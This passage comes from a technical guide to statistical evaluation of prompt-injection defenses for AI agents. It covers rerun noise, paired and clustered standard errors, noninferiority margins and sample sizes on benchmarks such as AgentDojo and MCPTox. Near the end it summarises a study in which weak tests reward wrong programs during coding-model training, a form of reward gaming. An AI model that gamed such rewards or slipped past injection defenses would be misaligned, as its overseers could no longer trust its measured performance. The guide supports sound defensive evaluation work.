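The increase in the second row is suspicious, because the change did not affect anything those tasks depend on. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the hosted model may have drifted during the experiment, and they call the effect on utility "suggestive rather than established". The agent called the renamed tool in 99.6% of the relevant runs both before and after the change, so it was not avoiding the tool. The measure is closer to utility under attack than to benign utility, as they describe it, because the runs contained injections. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat each combination of task and injection as independent, although combinations that share a user task probably tend to succeed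 or fail together.

The same paper contains an accidental test of rerun noise, again for attack success. On another benchmark, MCPTox, two of the renaming schemes produced identical text in all 203 cases. GPT-5-mini ran every case three times under each scheme. Compared with the original names, the attack success rate was 1.0 point lower under one scheme and 3.1 points lower under the other, so identical tests differed by about two points.

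### A two-point loss in a single run

Suppose each agent runs once and the defended agent scores two points lower. On 500 tasks, with the median standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A defense with no effect on the score would then appear to lower it by two points or more about 17% of the time. On AgentDojo, two points is two tasks. If one task in ten changes its result between runs, a second run of the undefended agent will score at least two tasks lower about 31% of the time. Chance can also hide a real loss. On the 500 tasks, a defense that truly lowers the score by five points would appear to lower it by two or less about 8% of the time.

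The lower bound from a paired analysis already allows for some variation between runs, because chance losses and gains on individual tasks widen the interval. But the usual formula assumes that tasks vary independently, so it doesn't account for anything that affects many tasks in the same run, such as an overloaded server, a changed model or a single hash seed for the whole benchmark. Bounite and Iklassov checked this assumption by comparing undefended agents with themselves under different seeds. The variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce, so an interval based on independence would have to be about 30% wider. When each case had its own random tool order, the variance was 0.9 times what independent cases would produce.

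The evaluator can alternate between the two agents task by task, on the same servers, so that slow changes don't favor one agent. Karamchandani and colleagues randomized the order of whole test conditions, which leaves more time for a hosted model to change between conditions. Repeating the comparison on several days also helps, as long as the evaluator doesn't count repeats of a task as new tasks.

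A fixed seed makes a result repeatable but not necessarily representative. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defense that repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 points with another. Anyone with the same set-up could reproduce either figure exactly, because each seed always produces the same tool orders. The reduction averaged 4.8 points over eight new keys, with the same tool orders for both agents.

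Once a defense changes the text that the model reads, the same random numbers can select different tokens, so using the same sampling seed for the agents with and without the defense doesn't remove random differences between their results. It is better to choose several seeds before the first run, use each one for both agents, and report all the results.

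## Analysing repeated runs and related tasks

Repeated runs average out only some of the noise in a comparison. Before calculating an interval, the evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about the tasks in the benchmark or about similar tasks in general. Enough runs can settle a claim about the benchmark's tasks, but a claim about similar tasks stays uncertain because a different set might have shown a larger loss.

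### These tasks or tasks like them

Suppose a company's agent runs the same 40 workflows every night and the evaluator tests all 40. No other tasks matter, so the only uncertainty is how the results would change if both agents ran again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example, a driving theory test whose questions are public.

Benchmark tasks, such as paying bills in AgentDojo's simulated bank, usually represent a larger class of work, and D, the true difference in benign utility, refers to that whole class. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. People write benchmark tasks by hand and don't draw them at random, so an interval based on this assumption probably still understates the uncertainty.

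The standard error can differ a lot depending on whether a claim is about only the tested tasks or about similar tasks too. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) ran a small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks, then repeated this in a second session. Over the eight attempts at each task, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. The score from one session has a standard error of 1.0 points for a claim about only these tasks and about 3.0 points for a claim about similar tasks. Treating the 512 runs in a session as independent gives 1.75 points, which is wrong for both claims.

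### What more runs can reduce

Miller's framework separates the two sources of uncertainty. For n tasks and K runs per agent on each task,

variance of the difference = (T + (R₁ + R₂) / K) / n.

T is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the two agents' success rates. R₁ and R₂ are the run-to-run variances of a single result for the undefended and the defended agent, averaged over tasks. With pass/fail scoring, each R is half the share of tasks on which two runs of the same agent disagree.

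The formula follows from treating each result as the agent's true success rate on that task plus some luck. Averaging K independent runs divides the variance of the luck by K. Subtracting one agent's average from the other's removes the task difficulty they share, leaving the true difference on that task and the luck of both agents. Averaging over n independent tasks then divides the variance of both by n. Adding tasks therefore reduces both sources of uncertainty, while adding runs per task reduces only the luck.

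In the example with 300 tasks, a single run of each agent gave 16 losses and 12 gains, with a total variance of 0.0932 per task. If two identical runs of either agent disagree on 8% of tasks, then R₁ and R₂ are 0.04 each, and T is 0.0932 − 0.08 = 0.0132. A defense that makes four tasks fail every time and has no effect on the other 296 would produce these numbers. Chance adds 12 losses and 12 gains, and the four broken tasks bring the losses to 16.

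If identical runs disagree on only 4% of tasks, T is 0.0532. In that case, the defense might permanently break ten tasks and fix six others. The table shows the effect of more runs in each case if the observed difference stayed at −1.33 points.

| Runs per agent | Standard error (8% disagreement) | Lower bound | Standard error (4% disagreement) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | −4.23 | 1.76 | −4.23 |
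| 2 | 1.33 | −3.52 | 1.56 | −3.90 |
| 5 | 0.99 | −2.96 | 1.43 | −3.68 |
| 10 | 0.84 | −2.71 | 1.38 | −3.60 |
| Unlimited | 0.66 | −2.42 | 1.33 | −3.52 |

Five runs are just enough to meet a three-point margin with 8% disagreement, but no number of runs would be enough with 4%. If the claim covers only these 300 tasks, T drops out of the formula, and the lower bounds with five runs become −2.5 and −2.2 points, respectively.

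Wang's measurements suggest that the 8% case is more typical. In paired comparisons between language models, noise from runs usually exceeded noise from the choice of tasks. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from the choice of tasks was typically less than half the standard error from runs. It was about a sixth of the standard error from runs when Wang compared two coding agents being trained from the same model. In that case, averaging 36 runs would shrink the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

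A defended agent and an undefended one usually share a model, which should also keep T small. But Wang did not study defenses, and some defenses break particular tasks every time, as when a tool filter leaves out a tool the task requires. Some agents also vary so little between runs that repeating the runs is mostly a waste of money. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. The agent got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on the other six in none.

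An evaluator can estimate T from a pilot with a few runs per task. The variance of the observed task-level differences overestimates T because it includes some random variation between runs, so the evaluator has to subtract (R₁ + R₂) / K. Wang found that, with five runs per question on MATH500, estimates without this correction were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### From runs to a lower bound

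The noninferiority test itself doesn't require separate estimates of T and R. For a claim about tasks like these, the procedure is:

1. For each task, average the results of each agent's runs.
2. Subtract the undefended agent's average from the defended agent's. A task that the undefended agent passes five times out of five and the defended agent four times gets −0.2.
3. Average these differences over all tasks.
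4. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by √n to get the standard error.
5. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the average difference and check whether the result is above −m.

Alternatively, the evaluator can bootstrap by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, does this with 65 tasks and five runs per task. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) resamples the tasks and then the three runs within each selected task. The second step counts some of the variation between runs twice, since the task averages already contain it, so the interval is somewhat too wide. This makes noninferiority harder to show, which is safer than making it too easy.

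A much more dangerous mistake is to count every run as a separate case. Suppose a defense makes 3 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks fail every time, has no other effect, and neither agent's results vary between runs. After five runs of each agent, the observed loss is 3.1 points. Treating the 485 runs per agent as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points and a lower bound of −4.4, which meets a five-point margin. But the 15 failed runs come from only three tasks. Counting 97 cases instead gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a lower bound of −6.0, so the defense fails the test.

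The error is smaller when results vary between runs, because each run then adds information. With the variances from the 8% case above, the incorrect standard error on AgentDojo would be 1.4 points and the correct one 1.7. If results hardly vary between runs, the data are effectively one run per task, and the evaluator can apply Tango's method to the first run of each task.

Nguyen used a sign-flip test over tasks in an experiment on four changes to the coding agent's prompts, with 231 tasks and four runs per task for each version. If a change has no effect, the changed agent is as likely to succeed one time fewer on a task as one time more. The test therefore compares the observed total difference with the totals from every possible way of flipping the signs of the task-level differences. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from its prompts produced the largest apparent loss, 2.1 points,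 with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +0.4. Taken alone, this interval would meet a five-point margin but not a three-point one. However, it assumes that the change shifts every task by the same amount, which is a poor description of a defense that breaks only a few tasks.

For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator can compare whole runs. Bounite and Iklassov use a randomization test, which reassigns the labels "defended" and "undefended" among the runs in every possible way. Six runs of each agent allow 924 assignments. In simulations based on attack success, this test detected an artificial three-point effect every time, while McNemar's test on single runs detected it 29.5% of the time. To test noninferiority, the evaluator first adds the margin to each defended score. The test tolerates disturbances that affect many tasks in one run, because it treats each run as one observation.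 But three runs per agent allow only 20 assignments, so the one-sided p-value can't fall below 5%.

### Tasks that share an environment or template

Tasks can be related even if each appears only once. Ten tasks may use the same inbox, or differ only in the names and amounts filled into a template. If a detector flags one email in that inbox, all ten tasks may fail, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks.

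A clustered standard error accounts for this. For each task, take its difference minus the average difference over all tasks. Add up these deviations within each group of related tasks, square each group's total, and add up the squares. Then

clustered standard error = √(sum of squared group totals) / n.

Deviations in opposite directions cancel within a group, while deviations in the same direction build up. If tasks in a group are no more alike than other tasks, the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

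Suppose the 300 tasks come from 60 templates with five tasks each, and the four broken tasks share a template. With five runs per agent and 8% disagreement between identical runs, the standard error rises from 0.99 to about 1.5 points. The lower bound falls from −2.96 to −3.8, so the defense no longer meets a three-point margin.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three question sets:

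| Question set | What the related questions share | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | the same problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | a passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, but their ratios are very different, so an evaluator can't assume a standard correction. These ratios are also for the scores of single models. In a paired comparison, the correction depends on whether the defense has a similar effect on tasks in the same group, and its effects may differ even if those tasks are equally difficult.

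Hong and colleagues test noninferiority in clustered data using a Wald test with a clustered standard error. The method works for accuracy and for more complicated scores. In their simulations with strongly related observations, ordinary 95% intervals often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time, while clustered intervals contained it about 91% to 95% of the time.

They also applied the test to phone sensor data, which a program uses to recognize whether someone is walking, sitting or doing one of four other activities. The final comparison had 25 people with hundreds of measurements each. A simplified program scored 7.2 points lower than the original. The standard error was 0.4 points when the measurements were treated as independent and 1.3 when they were grouped by person. The loss was so large that the simplified program failed the 3.6-point margin either way, but with a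 smaller loss, the result could have depended on which standard error was used.

When there are several levels of grouping, Hong and colleagues recommend using the highest level at which the groups are independent. An agent's runs belong to tasks, and tasks may belong to templates, in which case the template is the right group. The same method handles repeated runs of unrelated tasks, with each task as a group. If every task has the same number of runs, this gives essentially the same standard error as averaging each task's runs first.

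Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups, even if each group contains many tasks. Nguyen simulated a rule for accepting improvements that included a clustered test at the 2.5% level. When a change broke a fifth of the software repositories but had no effect on average, the rule accepted it 7.5% of the time with 18 repositories and 8.4% with 20. A defense that ruins performance in one type of environment poses the same risk, because a small sample may contain hardly any environments of that type. Hong and colleagues suggest small-sample corrections or a bootstrap that resamples groups, but neither provides information about untested environments.

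AgentDojo has only four suites, which is too few to support a claim about new environments. An evaluator can still support a claim about similar tasks in these four environments by measuring the variation between tasks within each suite, grouping tasks that share a template or document, and reporting the result for each suite. If one suite accounts for most of the performance loss, a claim about agents in general is hard to defend.

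### Comparing the undefended agent with itself

A good way to check the whole procedure is to compare two sets of runs from the undefended agent. The true difference is zero, so a clear loss means something is wrong with the experiment or the analysis. The two sets should have the same number of runs as the real comparison and go through the same scripts.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes such a check in its study of methods for making models cheaper to run. The unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and another model rated the answers on a seven-point scale. The average difference between the two sets was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The whole interval is within Kaplan's equivalence limit of 0.3 points in either direction.

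Kaplan also tested a version that ran through the new software but, in theory, produced answers with the same probabilities as the original. During development, this test exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses in quality. A defense can be tested in a similar way by installing it with all its decisions set to "allow". If the agent then completes fewer tasks, the problem lies in the surrounding software, such as a wrapper that cuts off long tool outputs.

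Comparing an agent with itself can also reveal a faulty statistical test. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly split data from an agent's users into halves with no real difference between them. A test that treated each conversation turn as independent gave a false positive on at least one of seven measures in 98% of the splits. A test that grouped turns by user, with thresholds tuned on half of the splits, did so in 4.5% of the other half.

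A single self-comparison is a weaker check, since a faulty procedure can produce a difference near zero by luck. Nguyen's coding agent scored 1.17 points lower in its second session, and the expected standard deviation of such a difference was 1.44 points. This result is consistent with the estimated noise but does not prove that the estimate is correct. Self-comparison also can't show whether the tasks are representative, because both sets of runs use the same tasks.

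Interleaving the two agents' runs helps keep changes in the model or server during the experiment from affecting one agent more than the other. Nguyen ran all versions of the agent back to back for each task and repeat, and varied which went first. About an hour into the experiment, another program took up part of the graphics card's memory, and three interruptions followed. Interleaving spread these disturbances across all versions.

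Both agents must also start each task from the same state. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an experiment in which one system received the original code and the other a modified copy. Jarmak rejected the pairing because the tasks differed even though their names matched. When runs are interleaved, the evaluator has to reset the environment before each run, or the second agent may find an invoice that the first has already paid.

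### Lower temperature and the best of several attempts

Miller argues against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise instead of repeating runs, unless the agent will also run at that temperature in use. In Miller's example with true/false questions, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. The variance of its success rate between questions is 1/12, and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the run-to-run variance but triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

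The total variance for a single run is 1/4 in both cases, so lowering the temperature doesn't help. It also makes repeated runs less useful, because they could have averaged out the 1/6 but can't reduce variance between questions. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, where run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and task noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

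Some evaluators combine the runs differently and count a task as passed if the agent succeeds in most attempts, or in at least one. This changes the quantity they measure. Suppose the undefended agent passes every task 90% of the time and the defended agent 80% of the time:

| Scoring rule | Undefended | Defended | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |
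| Success in at least three of five runs | 99.1% | 94.2% | 4.9 |
| Success in at least one of five runs | 99.999% | 99.97% | 0.03 |

A defense can clearly fail a five-point margin when runs are averaged but pass under either of the other rules. The majority rule can also exaggerate a loss. If the success rate drops from 50% to 40%, the loss is 10 points on average but 18 points under the majority rule.

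These rules are appropriate when the product works that way. For example, a coding agent might write five versions of a program and submit one that passes the tests. Wang points out that with a reliable checker, a model that solves each problem occasionally is more useful than one that only ever solves the same half. But an agent that sends emails or transfers money can't try five times and keep the best attempt, so its benign utility should be measured as the average over single attempts.

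### Success on every attempt

Users who give an agent the same job every day also care whether it succeeds every time. The benchmark τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. A defense can reduce pass^k far more than it reduces average performance.

Suppose the undefended agent always passes the same 80% of tasks and never passes the others, and a detector mistakenly stops one run in 20 at random. Average benign utility falls from 80% to 76%, a loss that a five-point margin would allow. But the chance of five successes in a row on a task the agent can do is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so pass^5 falls from 80% to 62%, a loss of 18 points.

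If reliability matters for the product, the plan should include pass^k as a separate outcome with its own margin. With exactly five runs per task, as in *DeltaScience*, each agent either passes a task in all five runs or it doesn't. The pass^5 results therefore fit into a two-by-two table again, and Tango's method applies if the tasks are unrelated.

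## How many tasks and runs are needed

A noninferiority test with too few tasks is usually inconclusive, even if the defense does no harm. An evaluator can estimate the required number of tasks beforehand from the margin, the discordance rate and the true loss that the defense might cause. The usual target is 80% power, which means an acceptable defense with that true loss would have an 80% chance of passing the test.

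### One run per task

Suppose each agent runs once on n tasks and the defense makes no difference on average. The standard error (SE) of the difference is then √(discordance rate / n). At the 5% level, the defense passes if the observed difference is above −m + 1.645 SE. The observed difference varies around zero by chance, and in 80% of evaluations it is above −0.842 SE. The power is therefore 80% when m is 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, standard errors. Solving for n gives

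n ≈ 6.18 × discordance rate / m²,

with m written as a fraction, so that five points is 0.05. At the stricter 2.5% level, 7.85 replaces 6.18, which means about 27% more tasks. The table gives the number of tasks at the 5% level.

| Margin, in points | 5% discordance | 10% discordance | 20% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 773 | 1,546 | 3,091 |
| 3 | 343 | 687 | 1,374 |
| 5 | 124 | 247 | 495 |
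| 10 | 31 | 62 | 124 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks, while halving the discordance rate only halves it.

These numbers apply to a defense with no true loss. If the defense lowers benign utility by d, the test has to distinguish d from m, so m − d replaces m in the formula. With a five-point margin and 10% discordance, the requirement rises from 247 tasks to 386 for a true loss of one point, 687 for two points and 1,546 for three. An evaluator who runs only 247 tasks would confirm noninferiority just 44% of the time if the true loss were two points. Most defenses probably lower utility somewhat, so it is safer to plan for a loss of about a point. A true gain of one point would lower the requirement from 247 tasks to 172.

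Many evaluators have a fixed benchmark and need to know which margin it can support. Solving the formula for the margin m gives m ≈ 2.49 × √(discordance rate / n).

| Tasks | Smallest margin at 10% discordance | Smallest margin at 20% discordance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (AgentDyn) | 10.2 points | 14.4 points |
| 97 (AgentDojo) | 8.0 points | 11.3 points |
| 300 | 4.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |

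A five-point margin is realistic with a single run of AgentDojo only if the agents with and without the defense get different results on fewer than four of the 97 tasks.

### Checking the plan by simulation

The formula is rough when only a few discordant tasks are expected. It also slightly overstates the power of Tango's method, which uses the standard error that would apply if the defense really lowered performance by m points. A short simulation avoids both problems. It randomly assigns each task a loss, a gain or neither, using the assumed probabilities, then calculates Tango's lower bound, and repeats this 10,000 times. The power is the share of repetitions that pass. The table shows the expected results when losses and gains are equally likely.

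| Margin, in points | Discordance | Tasks from the formula | Expected discordant tasks | Power with Tango's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 247 | 25 | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 62 | 6 | 71% |
| 10 | 5% | 31 | 1.6 | 52% |

In the last row, a single loss fails the defense unless at least two gains offset it, and even a harmless defense fails almost half the time. In the second row, increasing the number of tasks from 62 to 77 raises the power to about 81%.

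Formulas of this kind work better with several hundred tasks. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated comparisons on 500 questions, choosing true differences for which the formula predicted 80% power. The median power was 79% for the standard McNemar test and the paired bootstrap, and 76% for the exact McNemar test. These were tests for a difference, but they rely on the same approximation.

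### Estimating the discordance rate

The most direct way to estimate the discordance rate is to run both agents on the same tasks in a pilot. A script can report the total number of discordant tasks without showing which agent did better, so the pilot can't influence the choice of margin. Small pilots are imprecise, though. If 5 of 50 tasks are discordant, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. With a five-point margin, the full evaluation would need 82 tasks at the low end of that interval and 539 at the high end. An evaluator who can't run a larger pilot should plan with a rate in the upper part of the interval.

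Two runs of the undefended agent also give a useful estimate of the discordance rate, even before the defense is ready to test. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) derives the relationship for agents that make medical decisions. For task success, the expected discordance between two agents on a task is the average of how often each agent disagrees with itself on a rerun, plus the square of the difference between their success probabilities. Because the difference is squared, a 10-point drop in the success probability adds only one point to the discordance rate.

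The undefended agent's reruns can still give too low an estimate of discordance, because the defended agent may be less consistent. For example, if the defense lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80% on every task, two undefended runs disagree on 18% of tasks and two defended runs on 32%. The expected discordance between the two agents is the average of those rates (25%) plus the squared difference in their chances of success (1%), or 26%. An evaluator who used only the undefended agent's 18% would run about 30% too few tasks. Discordance rises further if the defense makes some reliably passed tasks fail every time, because the two agents then almost always disagree on those tasks.

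Rerun disagreement varies too much between models for an evaluator to rely on a figure from another model. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases and compared six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Pairs of identical runs disagreed on 8.7% of the decisions. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If these were discordance rates on an agent benchmark, a five-point margin would require 62 tasks at the lowest rate and 586 at the highest. Sampling settings also mattered. At temperature zero, three of the four locally run models made the same decisions on every rerun. The pilot should therefore use the same model and settings as the final evaluation.

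### Disagreement matters more than difficulty

Singh calculated required sample sizes from 1,707 comparisons of compressed language models with their originals. The table shows results for three question sets and the pooled result, each calculated with its median discordance rate. The last column is calculated as if the two models had answered separate sets of questions.

| Questions | Median discordance | Needed for 1 point | Needed for 2 points | Needed for 3 points | 2 points, unpaired |
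|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 2,076 | 519 | 231 | 7,617 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 2,993 | 749 | 333 | 7,233 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 8,656 | 2,164 | 962 | 7,727 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 | 7,722 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU: the original models' median accuracy was 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU. But GPQA requires only about a third as many questions, because compression changed fewer of the results. Singh concludes that disagreement between the original and compressed models determines the sample size, and that intuitions about difficulty don't help predict it.

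However, discordance can also be low because many tasks are impossible for both agents. Suppose the agents disagree on 20% of the tasks they can do, but half of the benchmark is impossible for both. The overall discordance rate is then 10%, and the formula requires half as many tasks. But the impossible tasks also halve any measured loss, so the evaluator should remove them before estimating the rate. Singh also warns against applying the figures to kinds of benchmarks that the data did not include, and the data included no agent tasks.

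Singh presents these sample sizes as giving 80% power for an equivalence test, but the formula actually gives 80% power for a one-sided noninferiority test. An equivalence test has to rule out both a large loss and a large gain. When the true difference is zero, it fails to rule out a large loss in 20% of evaluations and a large gain in another 20%, so its power is only about 60%. Reaching 80% power means reducing each failure rate to 10%, which raises the multiplier in the formula from 6.18 to 8.56. The MMLU requirement for a two-point margin then rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. The published numbers are correct for evaluating a defense, which needs only the one-sided test.

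### Judging whether a benchmark is large enough

Kotawala proposes a "resolution ratio" for leaderboards, the number of benchmark questions divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. A ratio below one means the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size with that power. In one example, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The difference was just significant (p = 0.049), but the ratio was about one half. Of 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, 11 had a ratio below one, including all seven with gaps of two points or less.

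This version doesn't suit a noninferiority claim. A harmless defense produces a gap near zero, and no benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of zero, so the ratio would be low even if the evidence of harmlessness were excellent. The evaluator should use the margin instead of the observed gap and divide the number of available tasks by the number the noninferiority formula requires. In the earlier 300-task example, 9.3% of tasks were discordant. A five-point margin needs about 231 tasks, so the ratio is 1.3. A three-point margin needs about 641, so the ratio is less than 0.5, and an inconclusive result was likely from the start.

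Standard sample-size calculators can give badly wrong answers for paired data. Many are designed for two separate groups, and users may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation between the two agents' results. Kotawala tested this shortcut for success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. Detecting the difference requires 1,028 tasks, but the shortcut gave 515 with both G*Power and a common R package. These tools report the size of one group, so the shortcut leaves out half of the variance. Calculating the sample size directly from the discordance rate avoids this error.

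### Repeated runs or new tasks

With K runs per agent on each task, the discordance rate in the formula becomes the variance of the task-level differences:

n ≈ 6.18 × (T + (R₁ + R₂) / K) / m².

As before, T is the variance across tasks in the defense's true effect, and R₁ and R₂ are the two agents' run-to-run variances. The next table uses the two cases from the 300-task example. Identical runs disagreed on 8% of tasks in the first case and 4% in the second. The discordance rate is 9.3% in both, but T is 0.0132 in the first and 0.0532 in the second. The margin is three points, and the true average difference is assumed to be zero.

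| Runs per agent on each task | Tasks needed (8% disagreement) | Total runs per agent | Tasks needed (4% disagreement) | Total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 365 | 730 | 503 | 1,006 |
| 5 | 201 | 1,005 | 420 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 146 | 1,460 | 393 | 3,930 |
| Unlimited | 91 | | 365 | |

Repeats reduce the number of tasks but increase the total number of runs. If new tasks cost nothing, the evaluator should therefore run each task once and add more tasks. In practice, someone has to write each task, build its environment and test its checker. The cheapest number of repeats is

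K = √((R₁ + R₂) / T × cost of a new task / cost of one run of both agents).

If a new task costs $50 and running both agents once costs $2, this gives about 12 runs in the first case and 4 in the second.

Further repeats do little once (R₁ + R₂) / K is well below T. The two are equal at about six runs per task in the first case, while T is already larger with a single run in the second. With AgentDojo's 97 tasks and these variances, one run per task supports a margin of 7.7 points in both cases. Five runs lower this to 4.3 points in the first case, which is enough for a five-point margin, but only to 6.2 in the second. Even unlimited runs would leave the second case at 5.8 points, so a five-point claim about similar tasks would require adding new tasks.

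### Planning for related tasks

If tasks share a template or environment, the evaluator needs more of them. Survey statisticians calculate how many more with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (V − 1)ρ.

When tasks come in related groups, such as variants of one template, the evaluator multiplies the required number of tasks by the design effect, 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose a five-point margin needs 247 unrelated tasks, but the benchmark has five tasks per template and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the evaluator needs about 445 tasks from 89 templates. Using more variants of each template would reduce the number of templates needed, but never below about 50.

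In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well earlier results predict this effect. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template produces many problems with different names and numbers. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates. With 20 templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

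The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project had a correlation of about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects were still only as informative as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Published results from ten earlier systems predicted the increase in standard deviation to within 3% for a typical new system, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Results from three earlier systems predicted it almost as accurately. For a new benchmark, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

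Qiu's calculations are for a single system's score, whereas a defense evaluation needs the correlation between task-level differences, which may be much smaller. Kotawala measured this correlation for neighboring models on a leaderboard based on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median was only 0.001, but with groups that large, it nearly doubled the required sample. For one pair of models, the correlation was 0.036 and the required sample rose from 432 questions to 13,621, because the difference between their scores came mainly from a few subjects.

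### Fifteen tasks and 292 tasks

The evaluation in *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) was much too small for its margin. The researchers gave an agent a memory of failed tool calls, which blocks similar calls on later tasks. They wanted to show that the memory lowers the agent's success rate by less than 10 points, a margin they set in advance. They used 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and six variants of the experiment.

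Four of the six variants failed because their intervals were wider than the margin allowed. The two versions of the agent had different results on 5 of the 15 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 2 of the 15 with Claude Haiku 3. At those rates, a 10-point margin would need roughly 206 tasks for Sonnet and 82 for Haiku. Fifteen tasks could support margins of only about 37 points for Sonnet and 23 for Haiku, and the approximation is poor with so few tasks. Of two variants of the same Haiku set-up, one lost 13.3 points and the other gained 13.3.

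Averaging all six variants for each task gave a difference of zero, with an interval from −8.9 to +10.0 points. The lower end is just inside the margin, but the interval combines results from different models and set-ups, and 15 tasks are too few for a reliable bootstrap. Shihab and colleagues call the question unresolved and estimate that they would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

Zhang (2026) used a much stricter margin of 1.5 points in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and fixed it before collecting any data. The study concerns coding models trained with a reward for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Weak tests sometimes reward wrong programs, which might make the trained model worse. Zhang trained a small model five times with weak tests and five times with a much larger set of tests, then had each trained model attempt 292 new tasks eight times each. The models trained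 with weak tests scored 0.20 points lower on average. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the difference was −0.75 points, well within the margin.

With one run per task and 10% discordance, a 1.5-point margin would require about 2,750 tasks. Zhang needed far fewer tasks, partly because it used 40 attempts per task for each training method. If two attempts at a task disagree 20% of the time, 40 attempts would reduce the standard error from sampling alone to about 0.4 points.

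The other reason is that the claim is narrower. Zhang treats each training run as one observation, so the result mainly shows what would happen if someone retrained the models and tested them on the same tasks. A claim about other, similar tasks would require T to be below about 0.011, even with unlimited runs. This is roughly equivalent to weak-test training reliably breaking or fixing no more than three of the 292 tasks. An exploratory analysis suggests that the effect depends on the task. On 47 tasks whose original tests were known to accept wrong programs, the models trained with weak tests scored 1.6 points lower, slightly more than the margin.

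Zhang's design is a good one to follow for defenses that retrain the agent. Repeated runs of one trained model can show how that model performs, but supporting a claim about the training method also requires testing several separately trained models.

### What to do when there are too few tasks

The plan from the section on margins had 600 email and calendar tasks and a two-point margin. If 10% of tasks are discordant and each agent runs each task once, the plan has only about 46% power. The evaluator can respond in several ways, preferably before the main runs begin.

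The plan needs about 950 more tasks if the new tasks are unrelated to each other and to the existing ones. They should represent the same kind of work as the existing ones.

If most of the disagreement comes from run-to-run variation, as in the first case above, running each agent four times on each task would be enough. In the second case, a claim that extends to similar tasks would need at least 822 tasks, no matter how many times each agent ran them.

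**Widening the margin** to 3.2 points would make the 600 tasks sufficient. But in this example the defense stops being worthwhile at a loss of 3.1 points, so the wider margin isn't justified. It might be for an agent whose failures do less harm.

**A sequential design can reduce the number of tasks.** The evaluator tests the defense partway through and stops early if the evidence is already strong. Each extra test adds a chance of wrongly approving the defense, so the plan has to correct for this. An evaluator who applies the ordinary 5% test after each fifth of the tasks and stops at the first pass has about a 13% chance of approving a defense whose true loss equals the margin. A standard method from clinical trials tests twice, halfway and at the end, and uses 1.875 standard errors instead of 1.645 both times. With a five-point margin and 10% discordance, this raises the maximum from 247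 tasks to about 277. But if the defense causes no loss, the evaluation stops after about 139 tasks roughly half the time, and the average falls to about 210.

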